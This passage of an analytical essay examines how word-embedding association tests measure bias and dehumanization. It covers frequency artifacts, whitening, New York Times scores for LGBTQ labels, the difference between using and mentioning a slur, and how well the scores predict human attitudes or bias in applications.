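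With skip-gram, however, only the scores of very common words changed much. This is somewhat reassuring for dehumanization research, which mostly uses skip-gram and scores labels against disgust words that are rare in the news. But even in the smallest sample, "he" occurred 10,000 times, far more often than "homosexual" occurs in a year of the *New York Times*.

### Names and racial attitudes in American cities

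In 2022, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues asked whether embedding scores for American metropolitan areas match residents' racial attitudes (*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*). They collected 1.12 billion tweets, excluding retweets, posted from 214 areas between 2010 and 2014.

Many areas had too little text to train a separate model from scratch, so the researchers trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They ran a WEAT on each area's model, comparing European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, with higher scores meaning more anti-Black bias. They repeated the procedure five times and averaged the scores.

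They compared the scores with five other measures for each area:

- *Implicit bias* is the average result of the Implicit Association Test on race.
- *Explicit bias* is how much more warmly people who took that test said they felt toward European Americans than toward African Americans.
- *Racial resentment* comes from survey questions put to white respondents.
- *Opposition to affirmative action* also comes from surveys of white respondents.
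- *Residential segregation* is how unevenly Black and white residents are distributed across the area.

The table gives the standardized coefficient for the WEAT score, with asterisks for statistically significant values. Without controls, it equals the ordinary correlation.

| Controlling for | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
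|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Social and regional factors | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five correlations were significant and remained so after the researchers controlled for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. But three were in the wrong direction. Areas with more racial resentment, for example, had lower anti-Black scores.

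Once the researchers controlled for the share of African American names among all the names in the test, none of the coefficients was significant. Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to people using positive words more often than negative ones, and to embeddings placing words of similar frequency close together. Where few Black people live, Twitter users mention African American names less often, so the names end up closer to the negative words. The test score then indicates strong anti-Black bias even if nobody wrote anything hostile.

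This would also explain the correlations that ran in the wrong direction. If white residents' resentment is higher where more Black people live, a score that mainly measures how rare Black names are will be lower where resentment is higher.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the correlations are spurious, and the evidence for this is good but not conclusive. After they controlled for name frequency, the coefficient for explicit bias shrank only from 0.23 to 0.10, and the one for segregation from −0.19 to −0.12, so weak but real links remain possible. Name frequency also closely follows the share of Black residents, which may itself affect how people talk about race. Controlling for name frequency could therefore remove some of the real association along with the artifact. Running the same WEAT on shuffled tweets would have separated the two more cleanly.

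### Vector length and the choice of attribute words

Frequency can affect a WEAT through the length of the vectors as well as their direction. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) builds on earlier findings that the squared length of a word vector is roughly linear in the logarithm of the word's frequency.

Suppose a target vector w has length 1, and its product with each of two attribute vectors, x and y, is 1. By the researchers' definition, w is unbiased between them. If x has length 2 and y has length 2.5, the cosines are

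cos(w, x) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.50

cos(w, y) = 1 / (1 × 2.5) = 0.40

WEAT would record an association of 0.10 with x although none exists. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when each attribute list has one word and the vectors fit the corpus statistics perfectly, an unbiased word scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They note that this matters little for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which have similar frequencies in most corpora, but could matter more for pleasant and unpleasant words.

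They also show how easily the choice of attribute words can reverse a result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". The effect size has its maximum magnitude of 2 both times, because it can only be 2 or −2 when each target list has one word.

Ethayarajh and colleagues call both results highly significant, with p-values of 0, but p could not be below 0.5 if the test counted the observed split. The reversal is still a good reason to try several word lists, especially in studies that compare only two labels.

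The researchers then compared gender associations in Wikipedia with those in skip-gram vectors trained on it, using a measure that does not divide by the length of each attribute vector. For 200 neutral words, the average strength was almost the same (0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors). For 68 stereotyped words such as "nurse", it rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors. They attribute the increase to indirect links through shared contexts. If the same happens with disgust, the vectors could exaggerate a real association in the newspaper.

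### What whitening changes

In an August 2026 study, Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEAT comparisons on seven embedding models, before and after whitening. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results were no longer statistically significant, 10 became significant and 48 kept the same status. The table shows some of the effect sizes for the two static models, with asterisks marking the significant ones.

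| Targets and attributes | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.54* | 1.32* | 1.17* | 1.18* |
| European American / African American names (32 each), pleasant / unpleasant | 0.67* | 0.22 | 0.95* | 0.24 |
| European American / African American names (16 each), pleasant / unpleasant | 1.31* | 0.78* | 1.32* | 0.81* |
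| Male / female names, career / family | 1.89* | 1.81* | 1.72* | 1.63* |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female | 0.97* | 0.09 | 1.28* | 1.27* |
| Science / arts, male / female | 1.14* | 0.59 | 1.09* | 0.94* |

Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from comparing European American and African American names. African American names are often rare in training text, so frequency may be part of the reason, but Ono and colleagues did not test this and say the mechanism is unclear.

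The largest changes were in GPT-2. Before whitening, it placed weapons closer to pleasant words than it placed musical instruments (effect size −0.87). Afterwards, musical instruments were closer, which matches people's associations (effect size 1.05).

Whitening can change a test's result without making it more accurate, so the researchers checked the vectors against human ratings of word similarity. Whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with one set of ratings from 0.26 to 0.62 and GloVe's from 0.48 to 0.59, so the whitened scores are probably more trustworthy for these two models. For word2vec, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.66 on that set and rose from 0.44 to 0.47 on another.

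There is thus little reason to prefer either version of the word2vec results, even though three of the ten changed status. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting the scores from both before and after whitening. In a dehumanization study, a large difference between them would mean that the finding depends on a technical choice unrelated to the newspaper.

### "Homosexual" and the Slovene feminine forms

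Word frequency might explain part of the gap between "gay" and "homosexual", but nobody has shown that it does, and it isn't clear which way frequency would shift the scores. If rare words tend to lie close to negative words, as van Loon and colleagues argue, "homosexual" would be closer to disgust because it is the rarer word. But skip-gram trained on shuffled Wikipedia text gave the highest cosines to pairs of common words. If common words dominate the frequency-weighted disgust vector, this effect would put "gay" closer to it than "homosexual", the opposite of what Mendelsohn and colleagues found.

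The Slovene results weaken a simple frequency explanation. Feminine labels always had lower disgust scores than masculine ones, although they are probably much rarer. For migrants, the score for both forms together was almost identical to the masculine score in all three models, as expected if the masculine forms supplied most of the occurrences. In the *New York Times*, by contrast, the rarer label scored higher. A general rule that rare words score higher, or lower, cannot explain both results, though rarity could have different effects in two corpora with different training procedures.

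The feminine forms also scored lower for the control groups, retirees and firefighters. This suggests that the lower scores reflect something about feminine forms in general, such as their frequency, rather than attitudes toward migrant or lesbian women.

Frequency could also have affected the trends in the *New York Times*. Over the thirty years, "gay" became more common, the relative frequency of "homosexual" fell, and the gap between their disgust scores widened. The yearly models shared a starting point, and rare words move least from it during training. This may be one reason why the score for "homosexual" showed no significant trend.

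Word frequency probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the labels, since the difference also appears in measures that don't use word vectors. But those measures concern favourability and agency, so they can't show how much of the disgust gap is real.

### Which checks would settle the question

Mendelsohn and colleagues zero-centred the vectors, averaged ten models per year and included "American" for comparison, but none of these steps controls for word frequency. Zero-centring leaves the differences between common and rare words in place. Averaging doesn't help because all ten models for a year have the same word frequencies. The comparison with "American" can show a general change in the newspaper's language, but not the effect of one label becoming rarer. The researchers report no comparison at matched frequencies and no results from shuffled text.

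Word frequency may affect the Slovene significance test, because a label that becomes more common may move closer to, or further from, the random words the test uses. When Caporusso and colleagues compared paragraphs that mention Ukraine with those that don't, they found a significant difference for moral disgust (k = 0.095). Part of that difference could arise because "migrant" or the disgust words occur more often in one set of paragraphs than in the other.

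The simplest check is to shuffle the words within each year of the newspaper, repeat the whole training procedure, including the thirty-year model, and recalculate the scores. If "homosexual" were still closer to disgust than "gay", that would show that frequency alone can produce a gap. The gap might be a different size in real text, though, because contexts also shape the vectors there.

Matching the frequencies would be a better test, because it keeps the real contexts. The researcher could replace "gay" with an invented word in just enough randomly chosen passages that the invented word occurs as often each year as "homosexual". For 2014, this would mean about one in every 18 paragraphs that contain "gay". After retraining, the invented word would have the typical contexts of "gay" and the frequency of "homosexual". If it scored about the same as "homosexual", rarity could account for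 the gap. If its score stayed close to that of "gay", frequency would be a poor explanation. With so few passages, the result would depend on the sample, so the researcher would have to repeat the procedure with many different samples.

The same method would work for Slovene, with an invented word replacing some of the masculine forms until it is as rare as the feminine one. Using only singular forms would be best, since the masculine plural also covers mixed groups.

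## From association to bias, step by step

Suppose a researcher ran every check on word frequency and a label's high score survived them all. The researcher would then have good evidence of a regularity in the newspaper's text. "The newspaper was biased against gay people" is a much bigger claim, and it needs all of the following premises:

1. The score reflects the text and not an artefact of the method.
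2. It concerns the group, not the news topics or the choice of label.
3. The passages behind the score endorse the association and do not merely report it.
4. The endorsement belongs to an identifiable writer, to the newspaper as an institution or to society.
5. The association is unfair or harmful.

It is easy to jump from the top of this list to near the bottom. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue from low p-values and large effects that the associations in their vectors could not be due to chance and must "reflect extant biases in human culture". (Joanna Bryson, one of the three, later wrote that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were all "slightly mortified" by parts of that draft, so not every sentence in it is their settled view.)

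The vermin result is a good test case because the association has no factual basis. In the *New York Times* vectors, LGBTQ labels were closer to vermin words than "American" was. Mendelsohn and colleagues treat the distance as a measure of an implicit vermin metaphor.

### Rats without a metaphor

No one has ruled out artefacts in the vermin score, because no one has published scores from shuffled text or at matched word frequencies.

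The association could just as well come from the topics of the articles. In a New York newspaper, rats appear in stories about apartments, restaurants and the subway, and mice appear in medical stories, probably including some about AIDS. LGBTQ labels could therefore be closer to vermin words than "American" is, even if no writer thought of gay people as vermin.

Scoring the word "tenants" would be an easy check. Tenants complain about rats, and nobody reads those complaints as dehumanizing them. If "tenants" were closer to vermin than "gay" is, then a word could clearly be that close without a metaphor. If it were much further away, the result for "gay" would be harder to dismiss.

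The gap between "homosexual" and "gay" is even weaker evidence, because the two words mostly refer to the same people and the newspaper had rules about when to use each.

### The three paragraphs

Mendelsohn and colleagues found only three paragraphs in their LGBTQ collection that mention vermin explicitly, about one in 31,000. They print all three and say that each does so to criticize the comparison.

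In the paragraph from 1998, a writer mocks an organization identified only as "the council". The writer says that since the council couldn't stigmatize lesbians with AIDS, it "had to use real ingenuity to prove that they, too, are vermin". The writer puts quotation marks around a later phrase but not around "vermin", so the word looks like the writer's own summary of the council's attitude. If so, it was a critic of dehumanization who used the word in the newspaper, and the council may never have used it.

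The two paragraphs from 2004 concern remarks that Owens, a football player, made in a magazine about a former teammate. One quotes a speaker named Addessa, who calls "the equating of gay men to vermin" appalling and wants Owens's team to discipline him. The other describes Owens's day at training camp, where he signed autographs and tried to explain "incendiary remarks" that seemed to compare gays to rodents. "Incendiary" is the only criticism in that paragraph, which reports the comparison more than it attacks it, but none of the three writers endorses the comparison.

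The examples for moral disgust are similar. Mendelsohn and colleagues print four paragraphs that contain words from the disgust list, and in all four, someone other than the writer expresses the disgust. Two quote people expressing it, including Senator Helms. A third, from 2008, recalls a preacher who called gay men and lesbians perverts. The fourth, from 2013, describes bishops who told parishioners that their gay and lesbian siblings were sinners, and adds that people stopped listening to the bishops "for good reason". Four selected examples can't represent a whole newspaper, but they are consistent with the human ratings. The gap between high-scoring and low-scoring paragraphs was largest when raters judged people the paragraph only mentioned.

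### How a condemnation moves the vectors

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A speaker uses the word "bananas" in "Bananas have a peel" but only mentions it when pointing out that "bananas" has seven letters or reporting that Dan said it (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024, *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*). Similarly, someone who says that gay men are vermin uses the comparison, while Addessa mentions it to condemn it.

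The difference has little effect on word2vec, because "gay" and "vermin" have the same words around them in any short sentence that contains both, whatever its message. The table compares an invented insult with Addessa's sentence.

| Sentence | Words near both "gay" and "vermin", leaving out very common ones |
|---|---|
| Gay men are vermin. | men |
| The equating of gay men to vermin is appalling. | equating, men, appalling |

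The two words share more context in the condemnation than in the insult, so the condemnation may do more to bring their vectors together. It also puts "appalling" near "gay". People presumably use "appalling" in many of the same contexts as "disgusting" and "repulsive", so Addessa's revulsion at the comparison could raise the score meant to measure revulsion at gay people.

People who condemn a statement often repeat its words. Gligorić and colleagues compared 1,826 hateful or false statements with replies written to counter them, known as counterspeech. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement averaged 3.44 words. For example, one person wrote that feminism is a divisive force in society. Someone replied that people who know feminism only from its detractors come to believe that "feminism is a divisive force for society".

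Gligorić and colleagues then tested whether language models could distinguish use from mention. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When asked to detect hate speech, it wrongly flagged 9% of the replies. Its error rate was 12% for replies about Jewish people, 2% for those about LGBT+ people and less than 1% for those about migrants.

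GPT-4 misclassified 25% of replies to misinformation when the replies contained quotation marks and 10% when they didn't, even though quotation marks should have made the task easier by signaling that words were being mentioned rather than used. The researchers had expected the higher error rate, because people tend to quote word for word when the language is especially harsh.

When the researchers explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 wrongly flagged far fewer of the replies to hate speech, only 1.6%. It caught 78% of the real hate speech, down from 80%.

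GPT-4 is old, so its error rates don't tell us much about current models. But the improvement points to a basic difference from word2vec. A model that processes whole sentences can learn to treat insults and rebuttals differently. Word2vec has only one vector for "gay", and nobody can separate the insults from the rebuttals in that vector after training.

The distinction between use and mention doesn't perfectly match the one between endorsed and reported attitudes. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can mention harmful language to hide what they really mean. A columnist who keeps asking why so many readers call migrants vermin is only mentioning the comparison, but may well be trying to spread it. Removing every mention from a corpus would therefore remove some endorsements too.

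### Bias without a stated comparison

Three paragraphs can hardly explain a result that held over thirty years, so most of the vermin score must come from text that doesn't compare gay people to vermin. There may be a few more explicit comparisons in the arts pages, which the researchers used to train the vectors but didn't search. The rest of the text contains no such comparison, so its writers can't have been endorsing or reporting one.

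The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* that bias doesn't require a stated stereotype. This is the best reply to a sceptic, who could conclude that there is no bias here. Johnson imagines a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It finds the five people in its data who are closest in age to a newcomer and gives the newcomer whichever label most of them have. If most of the older people in the data are bad with computers, the program will label the next older person the same way, although its code contains no rule about old people. Johnson calls such biases "truly implicit" and thinks that people can have them too.

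By the same reasoning, a newspaper could present gay people as a contamination through its choice of verbs and settings, without printing a sentence an editor would object to. Deleting the three explicit paragraphs would then barely change the score. Johnson describes a similar difficulty, the Proxy Problem, in automated decisions. If a lender removes race from its data, its program may still discriminate through zip codes, which correlate with race.

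The analogy is imperfect, though, because a cosine contains no judgement about anyone. Johnson's program produces a judgement about a particular person, which we can compare with its judgements about similar people. To find a truly implicit bias in a newspaper, researchers would have to show that its writers describe gay people differently from other people in similar situations. For example, the writers might say that gay crowds "scurry" where other crowds "hurry", but Mendelsohn and colleagues give no such example from the newspaper.

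### Whose attitude it would be

The attitudes in a newspaper could belong to the individual reporter, the institution or society at large. Mendelsohn and colleagues attribute them to the institution, and they count quotations and opinion articles as part of its perspective.

Reporters leave out most of what they hear, and editors cut more. If a newspaper quoted a senator's disgust at gay men every week and almost never quoted a gay man, its readers would get a hostile picture of gay men, even if its journalists never wrote a hostile word themselves.

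But editors also choose quotations for reasons other than slant. Senator Helms wanted to reduce federal spending on AIDS patients, and he gave their "disgusting" conduct as his reason. Leaving that out would have improved the newspaper's score but told its readers less about a powerful politician. The definition also counts both Addessa's protest and the remark that provoked it as part of the institution's perspective, so it works for what the newspaper printed but not for what anyone there believed.

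To show that the selection was slanted, researchers would need to know what the newspaper left out. This is feasible for politicians, because full transcripts of debates in Congress exist. A researcher could compare all the speeches about AIDS with the passages that the newspaper quoted. If senators who expressed disgust had a much larger share of the quoted text than of the speeches, that would be evidence that the editors' selection was slanted.

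Claims about society are harder to support. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues treat their scores as roughly the average association among everyone who wrote the text, but they acknowledge that web text doesn't represent any particular population. They also suggest that language itself may transmit prejudice, because people absorb its regularities and reproduce them. They argue that researchers should rule out this explanation before blaming an unjust decision on an institution or on explicit beliefs.

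Within days, the historian Ben Schmidt objected in *Language is biased. What should engineers do?* (2016). He writes that it takes "an incredible belief in the power of language" to treat language as the default source of bias just because it contains bias, and compares this to confusing correlation with causation. He also complains that the draft moves too easily from similarity between vectors to meaning, since an embedding is only a compressed table of co-occurrences.

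Schmidt is right about causation, because prejudiced people would write prejudiced text even if nobody had ever picked up a prejudice from reading. Bryson accepts part of this in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)* (2017), where she writes that the team has shown only that children could learn prejudice from the way people use words, not that they do. The vermin result supports an even weaker claim about society because it comes from one newspaper.

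### What counts as bias

Even if an association were real, concerned the group and clearly belonged to the newspaper, people would disagree about whether to call it bias.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" to mean prior information, which any intelligent system needs, so the word implies no accusation. They distinguish morally neutral associations, such as those with flowers and insects, from problematic ones about race or gender and from ones that are simply accurate. To illustrate the accurate kind, they measured how strongly the names of 50 occupations were associated with women. The results correlated at 0.90 with the actual share of women in those occupations. They call harmful bias "prejudice" and argue that people can identify it only by its consequences, so purely algorithmic methods can't eliminate it.

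An advantage of this view is that it ties harm to how people use an association. A link between "nurse" and women would be unfair in a program that screens job applicants, but it could help a historian infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work. The researchers also admit that some cases are hard to classify. Their vectors reproduced a stigma against mental illness, compared with physical illness, that was known from experiments on people. They ask whether this is a prejudice, and who should decide.

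But few people use "bias" as a neutral word. Someone told Bryson that her team had "just proved prejudices are true", which she calls the most terrible thing anyone has said to her about the work. She answers that some associations reflect historical reality but others are plainly false. People still link the right hand with good and the left with bad, although almost nobody in Europe has believed this for centuries. An association between gay people and vermin would be just as false.

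Johnson also prefers a neutral definition, because nobody can generalize from limited evidence without making assumptions. For example, assuming that light comes from above helps a robot avoid obstacles. But she points out that an accurate association can still be a problem. If older people are worse with computers on average, discrimination may be the reason, in which case even carefully collected data will reproduce its effects.

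Many gay men were dying of AIDS in the 1980s, so a newspaper reporter who often wrote about gay men and disease together was describing something real. Helms later used the same connection to call gay men disgusting. Showing that an association is accurate therefore doesn't settle whether it is harmful.

Rozado thinks that associations with such different causes shouldn't share a name. His strongest argument is that anyone who calls an association bias on the basis of its score alone has to do so for every group. By most researchers' definition, the embeddings he tested were biased not only against African American names but also against old people, plain-looking people, the working and middle classes, and boys. Researchers had rarely looked for such results. Of the 28 papers he found on bias in word embeddings, 26 dealt with gender, and none considered that the bias might run against men.

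Some associations may have causes that few people would call discrimination. Rozado suggests that negative words might lie close to words for old people because people fear death. He wants one term for models that accurately capture real differences between groups, and another for models that harm protected groups because they get the underlying statistics wrong.

More precise terms would help readers, but a researcher has to know where an association comes from to choose between them, and the score doesn't show that. Nobody knows the cause of the vermin result, so for now "association" is the most accurate word for it.

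In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) focus more on the reasons for calling something bias than on the name itself. They surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that 32% had no apparent ethical motivation. Many of the others never explained what the harm was. They ask researchers to state what is harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. They excluded papers that use language technology to measure social bias in text, so their criticism wasn't aimed at studies of dehumanization in newspapers, but their questions suit those studies well.

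They distinguish allocational harms, such as a system unfairly denying people jobs or credit, from representational harms, such as a system demeaning a group or portraying it unfavourably. They consider representational harms important in their own right.

If the same is true of newspapers, this supports Mendelsohn and colleagues, who argue that repeatedly mentioning LGBTQ people in grim contexts could harm them, whoever is speaking. They cite Ott and Aoki, who argued that media coverage of Matthew Shepard's murder dehumanized him further by emphasizing the gruesome details, and stigmatized LGBTQ people by the way it framed the case. Coverage can apparently have these effects even when it condemns the crime.

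The vermin result is harder to defend on these grounds. It would harm LGBTQ people, either as readers or by making other readers think less of them. But readers don't see the cosines, so any harm would have to come from the articles, and the only ones known to contain the comparison criticize or report it. An experiment could test whether even these articles do harm. Researchers would give one group of readers articles that condemn a comparison with vermin and another group similar articles that condemn an insult unrelated to animals, then measure how human each group considers gay people.

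Blodgett and colleagues also recommend engaging with the people affected. Mendelsohn and colleagues selected their raters by location and by their work record on the site, not by sexual orientation, so their results don't show how LGBTQ readers would judge the paragraphs.

### What survives when a premise fails

If one of the premises turns out to be false, a weaker claim about the vermin result can often still be true.

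| False premise | What can still be true |
|---|---|
| The score reflects the text. | This training method and these word lists put LGBTQ labels closer to vermin than "American". |
| It concerns the group. | LGBTQ labels appear in stories that share vocabulary with stories about vermin. |
| The passages endorse the association. | The newspaper printed the association, but as other people's view or in order to reject it. |
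| The endorsement belongs to an identifiable writer, institution or society. | Some passages express contempt, but nobody can say how widely people at the newspaper or outside it shared it. |
| The association is unfair or harmful. | The newspaper linked the group with vermin, but without wronging or harming anyone. |

The last row is almost purely theoretical here, because if a newspaper really endorsed a comparison of gay people with vermin, hardly anyone would ask for further proof that it was unfair. The argument about vermin therefore depends mostly on endorsement, where the evidence is weakest. With occupations, the dispute is instead about whether the association does any harm, since nobody doubts that text associates nurses with women.

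However, a newspaper's coverage can do harm even if the newspaper doesn't endorse a dehumanizing view. Mendelsohn and colleagues could drop the claim that the *New York Times* had a dehumanizing attitude and still argue that its coverage made readers think less of LGBTQ people. They would then need evidence about readers instead of journalists.

The claim that coverage changed is also easier to defend than the claim that it was biased in any given year, because a constant distortion, such as the use of "American" in the names of airlines, can't produce a trend. "Gay" moved away from the vermin words over the thirty years. Unless changes in word frequency explain this, it came to appear in contexts less like those of "rats" and "cockroaches". Kinder writing or fewer stories about disease could have caused that.

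## Whether the scores predict human attitudes or the behaviour of AI systems

Researchers can also check embedding scores against evidence from outside the text. Scores that match what people report in surveys or how they react in experiments may reveal attitudes that are common in society. Researchers can also compare the scores with how software built on the vectors treats different groups, and a match means the scores can help identify unfair systems. Most of these tests have used pleasant and unpleasant words or gender stereotypes, so the results apply only indirectly to disgust and vermin.

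### Implicit attitudes

The original Word Embedding Association Test reproduced the direction of ten associations known from experiments on people, which is too few to show how closely text and attitudes match. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used 95 topics and about 200,000 completed Implicit Association Tests. Each test compares a pair, such as dogs and cats, astrology and science, or gay people and straight people. The researchers averaged the results for each pair and tried to predict the averages from ready-made word2vec vectors trained on news articles.

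They got the best predictions from a regression model trained on people's ratings of 13,915 words to estimate a word's pleasantness from its vector. The table compares this model with two versions of WEAT. R² is the share of the variation between topics that a method explains.

| Method | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT with the good and bad words from the psychological experiments | 0.13 | 0.36 |
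| WEAT with all the rated words | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Regression on the ratings | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Even the best method left about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. It did much better on tests that showed participants words (R² of 0.55) than on those that showed them pictures (0.12). It wrongly predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel.

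The vectors matched people's self-reported attitudes much less well. The regression significantly predicted only three of 11 self-report measures. The best match, with an R² of 0.13, was with participants' beliefs about how their culture sees the two things, rather than with their own feelings. An embedding score is therefore poor evidence that people consciously hold an attitude.

*Echoes of Culture* (Charlesworth and Cunningham, 2024) reports a similar contrast for 55 topics and about 100,000 Americans. Word vectors trained on contemporary English were strongly related to implicit attitudes but not to explicit ones. The relationship with implicit attitudes also held for vectors from 200 years of English books and from most of the 53 other languages tested.

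If very old books predict the attitudes of living people, much of the match must come from associations that hardly change. The match therefore provides little evidence that the scores track changes in attitudes, or that a newspaper's score for "gay" in 1990 reflects what people thought of gay people that year.

Van Loon and colleagues' correlations for American cities were no longer significant once they controlled for name frequency, so scores that match human attitudes across topics don't necessarily match them across places.

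A correlation between embedding scores and human attitudes does not show that reading biased text makes people biased. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* points out that conscious beliefs may guide both how people use words and what they associate with those words.

Bhatia and Walasek's study included only one pair for sexual orientation, straight people and gay people. The regression predicted a clearly more favourable attitude to straight people, and participants' reaction times showed the same preference. This is encouraging, but one pair isn't enough to show how well scores for sexual orientation match attitudes in general, and Rozado found no consistent association for sexual orientation across seven sets of vectors.

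Bhatia and Walasek also replaced the pleasantness ratings with ratings for disgust, anger, fear and other emotions, and these versions predicted the reaction times relatively poorly. This is only weak evidence against disgust scores, because the experiments measured whether people link a group with good or bad words, not whether it disgusts them. The disgust ratings also recorded only whether a word was related to disgust, whereas the pleasantness ratings ran from 1 to 9.

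### Surveys of beliefs about people

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked 247 people about 57 identities, such as "doctor", "thug", "mother" and "Arab". The questions covered 17 aspects, including how good, powerful, old or female people with each identity are, and how strongly the identity brings to mind institutions such as medicine or the family. They compared the answers, and three older sets of survey data, with scores from twelve ready-made embedding models, calculated in several ways.

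The average correlation was 0.32. The choice of model could lower it by as much as 0.35, but the belief being measured had an even larger effect. The match was good for gender and for links with institutions, and poor for race. An earlier study by Garg and colleagues found the same contrast, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity.

How accurately the embeddings capture an aspect seems to depend mainly on how much people's ratings of the identities differ. People give "mother" and "father" very different ratings for gender, so even a rough measure will put them in the right order. When most identities get similar ratings, small errors in the vectors are enough to put them in the wrong order. The variance of the survey ratings for an aspect correlated at 0.91 with how accurately the embeddings captured it. Joseph and Morgan warn that a different set of identities, with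 strong racial stereotypes and weak gender ones, might reverse the result for gender and race.

They also checked individual beliefs by counting how often the vectors correctly ranked an identity above or below others. About 75% of the rankings were right, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is slightly inflated because they first picked the best-performing method for each aspect. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs and much less predictable for moderate or disputed ones. For example, the vectors captured the perception that thugs and criminals are often Black but misplaced "liberal" on the same scale.

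Embeddings are least reliable for beliefs on which people disagree sharply, and Americans disagreed sharply about gay people for most of the period that the *New York Times* study covers. This is a reason for caution about the scores for "gay", although none of the 57 identities is a sexual orientation.

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022), a review for social psychologists, is more favourable, concluding that embeddings give valid and reliable estimates of bias, including subtle biases that people may not express openly. That seems fair for averages over many topics, but too generous for a single label in a single newspaper.

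### Bias in applications

Many computer scientists measured bias in vectors because they wanted fairer software. They assumed that removing an association from the vectors would also reduce unfair behaviour in programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no research that had confirmed this, so they tested it:

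1. They trained word2vec and fastText vectors and measured bias with WEAT.
2. They made more and less biased versions, either by removing selected sentences before training or by moving the vectors afterwards.
3. They trained an application on each version and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another.
4. They calculated the correlation between the WEAT scores and these performance gaps.

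One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. A biased program might link "he" to a physician and "she" to a secretary regardless of what the sentence means. The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For these, the researchers compared precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that the program flags).

No relationship held across all the conditions. For pronouns, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation. The choice of program could even reverse the gap in precision. Before any adjustment, precision with fastText was ten points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women, but with word2vec it was four points lower.

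The Spanish experiments included a test of bias against migrants, which also showed no overall relationship. The test was rough because the researchers represented migrants and non-migrants with first names that people consider lower-class or upper-class, since class is closely related to migrant status. Such names are also rare on Twitter, where people usually refer to each other by username.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the choice of word lists explained the earlier study's results. That study had often compared one bias with a different one, such as an association between men and mathematics with stereotypes about occupations. They therefore took the words for WEAT from each application's test data, and made 45 sets of vectors with varying amounts of bias. The table gives the correlations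 for word2vec, with performance measured by F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Application | Words from the application's test | Career / family | Mathematics / arts | Science / arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Pronouns, with grammatical clues | 0.91 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.14 |
| Hate speech against men and women | 0.21 | −0.11 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

When WEAT used the same occupation words and gendered words as the pronoun test, it predicted the pronoun errors very well, partly because the researchers had moved those same words to make the vectors more or less biased. The result shows that the program responds when someone pushes "physician" toward "he", but not that WEAT would predict the differences between unmanipulated vectors. Even vectors with a WEAT score of zero produced an F1 gap of about 0.1.

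Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech. None of the WEAT correlations was stronger than 0.33, whether the application compared men with women or white with African American writers. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, as when someone quotes an insult to condemn it.

Studies of language models with contextual embeddings have also had mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* reports that one variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in a program that guesses people's occupations from their biographies, while another popular measure correlated less strongly. That comparison covered only five models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an analysis that had found strong correlations, but used different datasets to measure the association and to test the application. The correlation almost disappeared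 (r² = 0.025).

### Newer language models

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, argue that a better measure can predict what language models write. Caliskan was the lead author of the original WEAT study. Her new measure, the Relative Probability Association Metric, uses next-word probabilities instead of cosines. It gives the model a sentence such as "These words are associated", followed by a target word, and records a score z for each word on a list as the possible next word. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

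p(v) = e^(z of v) / sum of e^(z) over all words on the list

Suppose the list is "filthy", "dirty", "clean" and "pure", and the scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The first two words average 0.37 and the last two 0.13, so the target is more strongly associated with dirt, by about 0.23 when calculated before rounding. Raising every score by the same amount would change nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

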